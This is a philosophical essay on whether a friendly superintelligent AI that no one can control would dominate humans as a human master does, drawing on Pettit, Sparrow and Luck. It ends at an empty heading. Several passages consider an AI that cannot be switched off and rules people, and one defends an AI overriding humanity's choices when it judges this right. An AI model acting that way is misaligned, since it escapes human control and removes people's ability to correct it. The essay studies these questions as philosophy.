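# Domination by Machines and Domination by Humans: Freedom, Dignity and Pride

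## What freedom, domination and dignity mean

Political philosophers have long argued about what, if anything, is wrong with living under a master who treats people well. A version of this argument about machines dates from 1970 at the latest. That year the American magazine Life published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The journalist Brad Darrach interviewed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, for the article about what might happen if computers came to run a country's economy or its nuclear defences. Minsky told him that people might never get control back and would survive only if the machines allowed it, adding that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

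Minsky was badly wrong to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. His remark about pets has held up better. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) starts from that remark to argue that even a friendly AI system would make slaves of people.

The remark naturally reads as a warning about luck, since an owner who is kind today may not be kind next year. Suppose, though, that an AI system has final power over human beings and always uses it well, so that everyone is fed, healthy and mostly left alone. Would people then lose freedom and dignity as they would under a human master? Might they lose more, or so little that "domination" is the wrong word? The answers depend largely on what these words mean, and philosophers have defined several of them quite precisely.

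### Freedom under a kind master

A slave in ancient Rome might have a good-natured master who lets him choose his work, live with whom he likes and say what he thinks, and who has never hit him. The law still allows the master to end all of this tomorrow. Is the slave free, at least while the master leaves him alone?

The slave of a kind master is largely free under the idea of freedom known as negative liberty, which holds that a person is free when nobody actually prevents them from acting. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely linked with this idea, pictured the options in a choice as a row of doors. Three centuries earlier, Thomas Hobbes had cared only whether people could get through the door they wanted. Berlin saw that this would let a prisoner become free just by learning to enjoy prison, so he required every door to be open, including those nobody tries. The slave seems to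 meet even this stricter standard, because his master has closed no doors.

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive the rival, republican idea of freedom, adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) imagines that all the doors are open but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion, so people walk through only because he lets them. Republicans conclude that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper. They call this freedom non-domination. Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. The Romans had already described the slave of a kindly master as living under *dominatio*. Pettit finds the same structure in a job from which the employer may dismiss people at will, and in a marriage where law or custom gives the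 husband powers that his wife lacks. Even if the husband wishes he did not have those powers, his wife still depends on his continued goodwill.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, answer that the slave's good treatment usually has conditions attached. If he stopped being respectful, the master would step in, so the slave cannot perform certain combinations of actions, such as speaking his mind and being insolent about it. These prevented combinations would then explain his unfreedom without a new idea of freedom. The explanation works well for ordinary masters, whose patience runs out, but it weakens as the master gets kinder. If the master would tolerate insolence too, he prevents hardly anything now and would prevent little more if the slave behaved differently, yet his legal power is as great as before. The two ideas of freedom differ most in the case of a perfectly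 friendly ruler, which is why the choice between them matters so much for a friendly AI system.

Berlin and Pettit both reject Hobbes's view that a natural obstacle takes away freedom just as a jailer does. Berlin counts only constraints that other agents impose as limits on freedom, and Pettit counts only control by another agent. On Pettit's account, someone kept at home by a flood lacks the capacity to go out, so the question of whether they are free to go out does not yet arise. He still thinks a state that cares about freedom should try to remedy such incapacities, which matter even more when they leave people at the mercy of someone else.

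### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit's best-known definition of domination, from *Republicanism* (1997), is that one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Sparrow quotes this definition, as does Gädeke in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019).

Interference covers more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a bicycle, where someone can interfere by crushing it, slashing a tyre so that the owner must mend it before riding, or persuading a gullible owner that only idiots cycle. A party can dominate without doing any of these things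 if it has the capacity to do them, but it must know that it has this capacity, since nobody can use at will a power they are unaware of having.

Critics find the condition far too broad. A nurse could always infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and any strong neighbour could knock down a weak one. If all of them dominate, domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. One reply is that the law and the likely reaction of other people deter such acts, so the nurse cannot do them at will in the relevant sense. Dorothea Gädeke argues instead that a passing chance to interfere is not enough, and that domination depends on the standing that a society gives or denies to people. Suppose a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder on the road. The robber briefly has the power to interfere, but it would be odd to call him the master, because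 law and custom still mark him as someone whom others may own.

In the 1997 book, interference is "arbitrary" when an agent can choose it or not at will and nothing forces the agent to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. This is the word most likely to mislead, because it suggests whim. An autocrat who gives reasons for everything and has not changed a rule in thirty years can still hold arbitrary power, because nobody could hold him to those reasons or rules. Pettit now stresses that to call a power arbitrary is to say that it is unchecked, without judging the acts done with it. On the same basis, republicans can accept law. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but they are not dominated if they can contest it and can remove the government that set it.

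Philosophers disagree about what the missing check has to be. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) sets out three readings and raises objections to all of them. Frank Lovett treats power as arbitrary when it is unconstrained. In Pettit's early work, power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. In his later work, it is arbitrary when those people do not control or effectively check it. The three readings will often give the same result for human rulers, but they may not for a machine. For example, builders might permanently fix a system to serve people's interests, so that nobody can alter it any more. Its design would constrain it and arguably force it to track those interests, but the people living under it would not control it. Pettit's later reading is easier to apply to this case because it does not require settling first what people's interests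 are.

The last part of the definition limits which choices count. Having no say over where to sit in a café matters much less than having no say over where to live. Republicans therefore concentrate on what they call the basic liberties, which include freedom of thought, speech, religion, association and movement, and the freedom to change one's job. These must be choices that everybody can exercise at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes.

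### The eyeball test

Pettit proposes a rule of thumb, the eyeball test, for how much protection people need in these choices to count as free. They have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any reason that comes from the other's power to interfere.

The words "good reason" make the test depend on whether others have power over a person, not on how timid or bold she is. A timid person is free even if she cringes before neighbours who have no power over her, and a slave is still a slave even if he defiantly stares his owner down. The test does not require equal wealth. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, provided the rich one cannot push the poor one around. The protection need not be perfect. Social pressure, or the prospect of being shunned, is sometimes enough to keep a powerful person in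 check without a law.

People can also be dominated without knowing it. On Pettit's account, someone who learns only years later that another person had power over their basic liberties was less than fully free during those years, however untroubled they felt. Domination differs in this way from what Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which is standing below another individual person in a social hierarchy. On Pettit's reading, subordination exists only where the people involved are aware of the difference in power.

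### Dignity, self-determination and pride

People who object to being pets often say it would be undignified. They could mean several things by this, and some of these objections are much weightier than others.

The most important sense of dignity is Immanuel Kant's. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasts things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, with persons, who have a dignity and no equivalent. Dignity in this sense is the standing of someone whom others may not treat as a mere thing or use merely as a means. All persons have it equally, without earning it, and bad treatment cannot destroy it. A slaveholder does wrong because the slave still has the dignity that the slaveholder violates. So if someone who follows Kant says that human beings would "lose their dignity" under a machine, they must mean that the machine's rule would fail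 to respect a standing people would still have.

An older sense of dignity is high rank. The Latin *dignitas* was the honour that went with a person's office and reputation, and the English word "dignitary" keeps a trace of this meaning. Dignity of this kind is unequal, and people can lose it. If human beings take themselves to be the highest creatures on earth, they could lose that place to a cleverer machine without losing any rights. Dignity can also mean the composure of somebody who behaves well under pressure. Even a prisoner can have this composure, and high rank does not guarantee it. Power affects conduct too, though less directly, because people who depend on a master's mood have reason to flatter him.

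Republican writers have a notion close to Kant's dignity, except that a society can take it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pettit's statement that domination deprives people of "standing among persons", so that they no longer have "a voice worth hearing". Other people grant or refuse this standing in daily life.

Self-determination can also be individual or collective. An individual has it when she directs her own life, including her work, her home and the company she keeps. A group has it when its members govern their common affairs. Either can exist without the other. The residents of a well-run colony may live much as they please and have no say in its laws, while the members of a strict religious order may vote on all its rules but have little individual control over their daily lives. The Romans distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the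 state. Republicans care about collective self-determination because a state strong enough to protect people from their neighbours is strong enough to dominate them itself unless they control it. Writers who follow Pettit tend to value political participation more for this protection than as a good in itself.

Finally, self-respect differs from pride. Self-respect is a proper sense of one's equal standing, and it does not depend on being better than anyone. Pride is satisfaction in what one is or has achieved, alone or as a member of a group. It can include self-respect, but it can also be vanity. A chess player who loses to a computer may feel her pride hurt, but she has no reason to think less of her standing as a person. The two are easy to confuse. The researchers whom Darrach met expected a machine more intelligent than man to deal a severe shock to "man's sense of his own worth", and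 Darrach wondered whether the human brain was outmoded. Those are worries about being surpassed. Having to ask a machine's permission would be a different injury, and it could happen even to people who had never been surpassed.

### How a machine can hold power

"Rule by machines" can describe at least three arrangements, and a conclusion about one of them may not hold for the others.

When people use a machine as a tool, the familiar questions about domination by humans apply with little change. A government that uses software to watch its opponents gains power, but that power belongs to the officials who decide what the software is for. Tools can also serve the people subject to power. Sparrow grants that AI can help people reach goals they have set for themselves.

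A machine can also act as an automated official, applying rules to cases without a person deciding each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in its 2025 revision that algorithms have replaced human managers in some warehouses and delivery firms. The algorithms assign workloads and set efficiency standards, and they dismiss workers who fall short or cut their paid hours. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. The owner of a warehouse could presumably change the system or turn it off, but workers may have no human superior to argue with.

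The remaining arrangement, a superintelligent ruler that nobody owns or controls, is hypothetical. Sparrow adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Writers call it a friendly AI if it is well disposed towards human beings.

The boundaries between these arrangements are not sharp. When Darrach asked why people could not unplug a computer that got out of hand, Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". An automated official could become very hard to remove for that reason alone, even if it were no more intelligent than the people it governs.

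### Three towns

An imaginary case helps to distinguish these ideas. Three towns lie in three mountain valleys, and daily life in them is the same. Food is plentiful, the houses are warm and people live long. Nobody leaves their valley between November and March, and nobody builds on the east bank of the river. The electricity goes off at ten every night. People in all three towns are about equally content with this.

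In the first town, a kind human autocrat set the limits and provides the comforts. He thinks winter travel is dangerous, wants to keep the east bank as meadow, and believes people need their sleep. He listens to anyone who comes to see him, but no law, council or rival can overrule him. He could close the road in summer too if he chose.

In the second town, the ruler is a friendly superintelligent AI that has set the same limits for the same reasons. No company owns it, no engineer can redirect it, and the townspeople cannot switch it off. It too could close the road in summer.

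Nobody rules the third town. Snow blocks the pass from November to March. The east bank floods, so a house there would not last. The stream fills the turbine's reservoir with only enough water to keep the lights on until ten. Good soil and hot springs supply the comforts. The future is no more certain here than in the other valleys, since a landslide could close the road in July, but nobody would have decided to close it.

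The case deliberately leaves out most of what makes real autocracies terrible. If the autocrat were cruel or the AI system careless, people would have plain reasons to prefer the snow, and explaining their preference wouldn't require a theory of freedom. Instead, the inhabitants fare equally well in every version of the case and can do the same things on any given day. The versions differ in where the limits come from and whether anyone could change them at will.

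Suppose a woman grows up in one of these valleys without knowing which one. She has planned her life around the closed road and the dark evenings, and has never much minded either. One day she finds out whether a man, a machine or the weather causes them. Has she learned anything about how free she has been, or about her standing among other people? If she would resent the man, should she resent the machine as much, or more, or regard it as she would the snow?

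## The case that machine and human masters are alike

If the woman in the valley learns that a man closed the road, republicans can say that something was wrong with her life there because he could have closed it whenever he liked. On Sparrow's argument, she has the same complaint if a machine closed it. His 2023 paper applies Pettit's theory of freedom directly to a superintelligence, and very little in it depends on what the master is made of.

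### The argument in steps

Sparrow writes in continuous prose. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets the argument out in numbered premises, which amount to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Freedom excludes domination, so people who should want to be free should not want a master.
3. A superintelligent AI would be a master, however friendly it was.
4. People should therefore not want a superintelligent AI to exist, even a friendly one.

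The argument for premise 3 is that anything able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, and a friendly superintelligence would have that ability even if it never used it.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the premises allow. Under premise 1, people should want freedom, but not necessarily more than anything else, so a large enough benefit might still outweigh its loss. Sparrow accepts this, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. He allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls the prospect "threat rather than promise". Luck questions the same step when he argues that people might do well to accept a master who interferes only for the right reasons. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, find that approach highly problematic, whether or not people understand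 how such an AI works. Luck's proposal also doesn't refute premise 3, on which the machine counts as a master like any other.

### Could a friendlier design leave people free?

Sparrow considers three machines that might seem to escape premise 3, each safer than the last.

One case is an AI that interferes only when this is in people's interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator who follows the same rule is still a dictator. Freedom has to be resilient, meaning that it does not vanish whenever a more powerful party decides it should. Power used in people's interests is therefore compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Luck quotes a similar remark of Pettit's about paternalism: someone who acts on his own view of another person's interests, and discounts hers, is still imposing his will. A superintelligence might understand people's interests better than they do and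 so make wiser decisions, but people would be no more able to overrule them.

Perhaps, then, the AI should ask first. In a proposal Sparrow takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI would carry out people's decisions, as an executive does, and would not decide for them what is good. Republicans have reason to like this proposal. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, recounts Pettit's example of a man who gives a woman the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice. If he asks for it back that evening and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. It would not be enough for her own wishes to happen to match those instructions.

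Sparrow grants that the proposal has some merit, but he rejects it because, as he sums up the republican view, power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to reason and justify what it does in terms its citizens accept. If they remain unconvinced, something must stop it, and in the last resort they must be able to overthrow it. An AI that consulted everybody and patiently explained itself would be listening to reason, but nothing would stop it if people rejected its explanation.

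Sparrow assumes that people could not stop a superintelligence, an idea he borrows from the writers he is criticising. They expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to limit its power, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly. He calls the assumption an article of faith. Readers who think people could keep control of such a machine can reject premise 3, but they also have much less need for it to be friendly.

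The hardest case is an AI that comes into existence wanting to serve human interests and never wants to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But he argues that the machine could still "eat" people (his comic shorthand for the worst outcome) if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to.

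This concession is hard to reconcile with what Sparrow says about the benevolent dictator. There he says that people must be able to resist if they are to be free, and they could not resist an AI with fixed desires any more than one whose desires could change. The concession fits Pettit's early view of arbitrary power, which Sparrow uses, but not Pettit's later view, because nobody would control this machine. A republican who holds the later view should probably withdraw the concession. It would then follow that people could not be free under an uncontrollable superintelligence, however it was designed.

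Sparrow also doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore that it would be "genuinely" intelligent. Luck replies that most people cannot form a real desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them being agents. He concedes that making many more desires impossible might be different. Luck has the better argument, but the dispute matters less than it seems to, because Sparrow has already said that people would be free if the machine were an agent that could not turn on them, and if it is not an agent, it is not obviously a master. Sparrow's case against the guarantee therefore rests on two practical concerns. He doubts that anybody could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he fears that fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

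### The eyeball test and the Roman slave

Sparrow then applies Pettit's eyeball test to AI. He observes that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that gazing into its security cameras would hardly reassure people that it thought of them as equals. He expects people to pander to it, much as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how their superiors will respond. He takes all this as a sure sign of domination.

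The eyeball test supports Sparrow's argument less than he thinks. He says that people cannot have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they will not be its equals, but this confuses ability with power. A chess grandmaster's neighbour is not her equal at chess but can still look her in the eye. If the test is only about the power to interfere, it repeats premise 3 without adding evidence for it. Pettit also excludes deference that comes from wanting someone's affection or patronage, so not all pandering would count. And people have little reason to pander to a ruler who is certain to treat them well whatever they do, whereas Sparrow's pets are anxious because their luck might run out.

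Most of the argument's force comes from human slavery. Sparrow's vocabulary of masters, slaves and dictators depends on the Roman example of the slave with a kind master. A reader who agrees that the well-treated slave is unfree traces this to the master's power, and then sees that the machine has the same power. This reasoning does not depend on what kind of being the master is. Sparrow jokes in a footnote that nobody worries about genetically modified superintelligent tapirs displacing humanity, but his argument would apply equally to them if they existed.

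The argument treats human and machine masters as the same in kind by setting aside much of what slavery involved. Owners sold slaves and lived off their labour, and free people looked down on them. A friendly superintelligence might need nobody's labour, and if everyone were equally subject to it, there would be no free people to look down on the rest. Some of the horror of the word "slave" comes from these other wrongs, so Sparrow isn't entitled to all of it. He needs only the part that comes from what slaves share with employees and wives who must constantly anticipate the wishes of someone who could make their lives miserable. He expects many women and employees to recognise this experience.

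### Is the machine worse in degree?

Pettit holds that non-domination comes in degrees, of both intensity and extent, so his theory allows one master to be worse than another. Sparrow does not compare machine and human masters by degree. A superintelligence could presumably reach into far more of people's choices than a human autocrat, who cannot watch everyone all the time, and it might be much harder to remove. But a human tyrant with good enough equipment could also reach that far and be that hard to remove.

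*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) identifies a difference between human and machine masters that equipment alone does not explain. Republicans know roughly how to deal with an existing institution that has too much unchecked power. They restructure its oversight, narrow its mandate or replace its officials. This can work because the people in charge of the institution are capable enough to monitor, contest and override what it does. If the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no faulty institutional design to repair, so a superintelligence's domination would be harder to cure than a human ruler's, though the wrong would be the same. The paper also warns that Pettit's theory was not designed to explain contesting the decisions of an agent that radically outperforms its challengers, and that extending the theory to such an agent will probably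 take new work. Sparrow extends it as though little work were needed.

Republicans can already find plenty of domination by humans. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea to advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence what people think and do without their noticing. People have limited power over these algorithms, but companies run them, so the masters here are people with machines. Sparrow thinks that work on friendly AI neglects power partly because negative liberty is so influential in the culture, and partly because that idea suits funders whose organisations already have vast power over their users. This may explain why some people find negative liberty attractive, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken, and the philosophers who defend negative liberty have a serious answer to the republican argument.

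### From ten per cent to zero

Carter and Kramer agree with republicans that people under arbitrary power are usually less free, and they attribute this to the probability of interference. As Moen describes their view, a person either has or lacks each particular freedom, depending on whether anyone prevents the action. Overall freedom comes in degrees and depends on how many combinations of actions are open to a person and how likely someone is to block them.

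Pettit objects that this would let people free themselves by flattering their master, who would then be less likely to interfere. Kramer replies with the example of a large bully called Barry, who stops Ernest from eating an apple now but will let him eat it later if he grovels. On Kramer's account, grovelling gives Ernest no new freedom, because he was free from the start to grovel and then eat the apple. Barry still prevents him from eating it without grovelling, but a ruler who requires no pandering imposes no such restriction.

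Suppose the woman in the valley would like to be able to make two summer trips over the pass, one in June and one in July. She has four combinations: both trips, June only, July only, or neither. The ruler decides separately about each trip, and there is a 10 per cent chance that he will stop it. The chance that both trips are open to her is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The chance for each single trip is 90 per cent, and she can always stay at home. On average, 3.61 of the four combinations are open to her. This is a much simplified version of the liberal measure, which counts every combination equally.

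The chance of interference could fall to zero because the ruler has become perfectly friendly, or because the townspeople have gained control of the road and he can no longer close it.

| Situation | Chance of a blocked trip | Combinations open, on average | Does the ruler dominate her, for a republican? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler sometimes refuses | 10% | 3.61 of 4 | Yes |
| The ruler has become perfectly friendly | 0% | 4 of 4 | Yes |
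| The townspeople control the road | 0% | 4 of 4 | No |

On the liberal measure, she gains the same amount of summer freedom from the ruler's change of heart as from the change in who controls the road. For republicans, the change of heart gives her no freedom, because the ruler could still stop her at will. Both results are the same whether the ruler is a man or a machine, if a machine counts as an agent.

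Defenders of negative liberty will say that the middle row is unrealistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026), which Carter co-wrote, the liberal argument rests on the empirical claim that, other things being equal, interference is always more probable under arbitrary power than without it. This is very plausible for human rulers, whose moods change and whose power passes to their heirs, but it is false by definition for a perfectly friendly superintelligence. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that the unfreedom of a slave who happens to have a kind master becomes a matter of likelihood and contingent fact. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether the liberal and republican definitions pick out one phenomenon or two that merely tend to occur together. If there are two, a perfectly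 friendly AI would be a case of one without the other.

In practice nobody in the valley could verify that the AI had zero chance of turning on the town. If the true chance were 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century would be about 63 per cent. Someone who cares only about negative liberty would have excellent reasons to refuse that ruler. But those reasons would depend on the risk, and Sparrow claims that the pets of a kind owner are unfree even if the owner is certain to stay kind.

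### What republicans reply

Pettit denies that making interference less likely can make anyone free. He holds that interference must be "inaccessible" to the other party, and Moen stresses that this means outside their power, however unlikely they are to use it. On Pettit's view, living under the protection of institutions is itself non-domination, or freedom in the republican sense, rather than something that causes it by making interference rarer.

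Taken literally, this standard would again make every strong neighbour a master, so republicans require only that nobody can interfere *with impunity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics ask how much punishment this requires. If the police catch 70 per cent of attackers, are pedestrians free? Even if the police caught every attacker, some people would still have been stabbed. These questions are awkward for republicans when the threat is a stranger in the street, but they do little to weaken Sparrow's argument. A superintelligence that no one can stop has complete impunity, so it would still count as dominating us even if republicans relaxed the standard considerably for strangers.

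Groups cause a similar problem, since enough people acting together could always overpower one person. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that this makes republican freedom contradictory, because a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. If he is right, Sparrow's citizens were never free, and the machine would only replace one master with another. Frank Lovett and Pettit answer that a crowd dominates only when its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious plan for acting together. Critics find this answer contrived and think that too many groups would still count as dominating. Even so, the answer distinguishes most crowds from a superintelligence, which could act alone.

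A more recent attempt to repair republican theory, by Sean Ingham and Lovett, could undermine Sparrow's argument. They propose that people may ignore a possible threat if learning for certain that it was not real would change nothing important in anyone's behaviour. Where custom lets husbands rule their wives, news that one husband is benevolent matters, because employers may now offer his wife a job. In San Francisco, where people expect husbands not to interfere, the same news changes nothing, so his wife is free. But news that a friendly AI will never turn on anyone would also change nothing in a town that has trusted it for generations, so the townspeople seem to count as free even though the AI has unlimited power over them. Critics of the proposal have made a similar point about a husband who could lock up his dying wife when everyone knows she doesn't want to go out. They add that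 a threat people can safely ignore is just a sufficiently improbable one, so the proposal again measures freedom by probability, which republicans set out to reject. Sparrow needs Pettit's stricter standard, under which the ruler's power counts even when everybody rightly ignores it.

The example of the kindly treated slave is still the best support for that standard, but it is weaker evidence about machines than about humans, because every human master has had some chance of turning cruel. People's belief that the slave is unfree is therefore based on cases in which power always came with risk, and they may be responding to the risk without realising it. Republicans can reply that a slave whose master had never broken a promise would still want his freedom in writing. He surely would, but Carter and Kramer can explain this as a wish for insurance. For Sparrow to be right about a perfectly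 friendly AI, the slave must have a reason to want the document even if he knew that he would never need it.

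## The case for accepting rule by a better being

Many religious believers think they already live under a ruler whom nobody could stop or remove, and most of them are glad of it. The philosopher Morgan Luck draws on this in his reply to Sparrow. He argues that if people should not want a friendly superintelligence because it would have unchecked power over them, they should not want God to exist either. Anyone who would be pleased to learn that God exists must think something in Sparrow's argument is wrong.

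Luck explains the stakes with an example about flying. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they normally arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, they would stay at home whatever the odds. On Sparrow's argument, a friendly superintelligence is like that hijacking, because even the best outcome would be bad. Luck tries to show only that this best case might be good. He does not recommend developing such a machine, and says that doing so "may well be very bad".

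### The comparison with God

Luck deliberately assumes little about God. The God of the Old Testament, who had a part in the death of Job's children, clearly held power that Job did not control, but many believers would not want to rest the argument on that story. Luck instead uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be good, since it would know which action was best and no irrational influence could draw it away. Luck's argument requires only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, and this God need never have intervened in the world.

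Luck then looks for a difference that would let someone welcome God's rule and still refuse the AI's. God's goodness isn't one, because people have no more control over a good God than over a benevolent dictator. God might consult people before doing something drastic, such as flooding the world, and some religious traditions hold that God has already given people some control through free will. Luck answers that free will is necessary but not sufficient for control in Pettit's sense. People who disliked God's decision still could not overthrow God. They would also fail the eyeball test by even more than they would with a machine.

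Luck also compares God and machines as agents. A perfectly good and rational God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, yet philosophers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent, so Luck infers that a machine unable to want anything unfriendly might be an agent too. This comparison gives believers a reply that he does not discuss. Sparrow concedes that an AI that could not act against people's interests would leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could build one. That doubt does not apply to God, whom nobody has to build. If God by nature cannot do wrong, God comes closer to meeting Sparrow's condition than any machine is likely to. God still might not meet it fully, since a good God might act against human interests for the sake of other creatures. The reply also won't satisfy republicans who hold Pettit's later view and insist on control.

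Luck also finds some support in Pettit's own work. After describing the state that could protect its citizens from domination, Pettit wonders in *Republicanism* whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could keep it going. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be rhetorical, as it probably is. Pettit was asking who could be relied on to run a system of checks, and an official who keeps to those checks is very different from a ruler whom no check could restrain.

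A bigger difference between the two cases is that a person can hope that God exists without doing anything to anyone, whereas a superintelligence would exist only because some people had built it and imposed a ruler on everybody else, including those who objected. Luck's version of Sparrow's conclusion is about what people should want to exist. The comparison works for that question, but much less well for the decision whether to build a superintelligence.

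Believers can also accept more of Sparrow's argument than Luck suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, an article on whether God's existence would be good, points out that someone can consistently believe that God exists and that God's existence has some bad consequences. A believer could therefore think that losing republican freedom under God is bad but that eternal life outweighs the loss. Sparrow already allows that sufficiently spectacular benefits could justify accepting a master. The comparison is awkward for him only if people lose no freedom under God's rule.

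### Philosophers who hope there is no God

Sparrow could also agree that people should not want God to exist. Some philosophers have said this for other reasons. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped he was right that there is no God, adding "I don't want the universe to be like that." The website Strange Notions notes that religious writers have paid the remark a lot of attention. Nagel guessed that this "cosmic authority problem" was common and explained much of the scientism of his time. He offered this more as a confession than an argument, since he was describing a feeling that might distort people's judgement. Penner, in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, calls his remarks cryptic.

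*Should We Want God to Exist?* (Kahane, 2011) defends the coherence of a view Kahane calls anti-theism. An anti-theist can grant that God would be perfectly good and need not point to the suffering in the world. The anti-theist claims that some valuable things are logically impossible if God exists, however well God behaves. People could never have complete privacy, because God would know everything about them. They also could not be fully independent or belong to a community of moral equals with no ruler over it. Kahane thinks it unlikely that God's existence would make the world as a whole worse, but he argues that it might make some people's lives worse overall. *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped* (Kahane, 2018) goes further. It argues that people could have the attractive things associated with God, such as cosmic justice and an afterlife, without God, and that the most desirable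 possible worlds are therefore godless.

Most of the drawbacks Kahane describes would also come with a superintelligence that nobody could remove, though some would be smaller. A machine can monitor people only where it has sensors or can draw inferences, so a person might keep some thoughts from it. As with God, it matters whether people could get the benefits without being ruled. If machines that did not rule them could provide the same medicine and prosperity, these would be no reason to accept one that did.

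*Should We Want God Not to Exist?*, an earlier paper by Luck and Nathan Ellerby, offers a new defence of the hope that there is no God. Luck's reply to Sparrow is aimed at people who don't share that hope. It isn't a defence of religion, and it gives Nagel, who shares the hope, no reason to change his mind.

### Having a purpose and having a maker

In his lecture *The Meaning of Life* (1957), Kurt Baier objected to a different feature of God's rule, which is that God made human beings for a purpose. He distinguished the purpose a person has when she does something for a reason, such as running to catch a train, from the purpose a corkscrew has because somebody made it for a use. Baier thought it degrading to regard a human being as having a purpose of the second kind. Asking a uniformed servant at a garden party what he is for would insult him, because it would put him on a level with a gadget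 or a domestic animal. On Baier's reading, the Christian picture of human beings does the same to everyone.

Believers can reply that people, unlike corkscrews, can understand God's purpose and adopt it as their own. A teacher who sets a gifted student a difficult task does not degrade her. This reply seems good as long as the student may refuse. Baier's complaint counts heavily against an AI that keeps people because they are amusing or useful, as owners often keep pets. It has little force against the ruler Luck has in mind, which would step in to prevent serious wrongs and otherwise let people choose their own purposes.

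Baier's picture also brings out a difference that Luck does not test. On the religious view, God made human beings, whereas human beings would have made the AI. John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, and so may not destroy themselves or one another. If Locke was right, God has a claim on people that no machine could have. If anything, people would have a claim on the machine because they made it.

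Making a person probably doesn't give the maker much of a claim over them. Parents make their children but do not own them. *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, denies that people may do whatever they want even with things they have made or bought, and points to good farmers as an example. Republicans have a further objection, because a Roman master could have valid legal title to his slaves and still dominate them. At most, then, a creator's claim could justify God's power over people, but it would not stop that power from being domination. That justification would still be enough for a believer to accept God's rule and reject the machine's.

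### Optimal freedom

In the end, Luck denies that people should want to be completely free, not that a friendly superintelligence would dominate them. He supports this by describing two futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, uses it to transform itself, and slides into extreme decadence despite the AI's efforts. People begin to fear for their life of luxury and decide to strike first against any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one.

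If the AI cannot act against human interests, humanity carries out its plan and in time destroys or dominates all other sentient life, but if the AI can do so when this is appropriate, it stops the attack. Luck thinks it obvious that things go better if the AI can intervene, even though it dominates the people it stops and they do not get what they want. He concludes that people should ask for an AI that never acts against their interests *for the wrong reasons*, rather than one that never acts against their interests at all.

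Luck therefore revises the premise that people should want to be free, adding that they should not want to be so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this optimal freedom, as opposed to maximal freedom. The ideal ruler would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere when that was right. Preventing an unjust harm would not always be a good enough reason to interfere. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom to bring up the child matters more. He thinks it would clearly be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette as punishment.

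It's not clear, though, which kind of freedom the ruler would be maximizing. A ruler that can stop a space fleet can presumably also stop a parent from scolding, and for Pettit it dominates the parent even if it would never interfere. Its restraint gives people more negative liberty. Non-domination comes in degrees, but the ruler can increase it only by putting some of people's choices beyond its own reach. The ruler described here seems to offer as much negative liberty as people can have under a power that covers everything.

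### Parents and children

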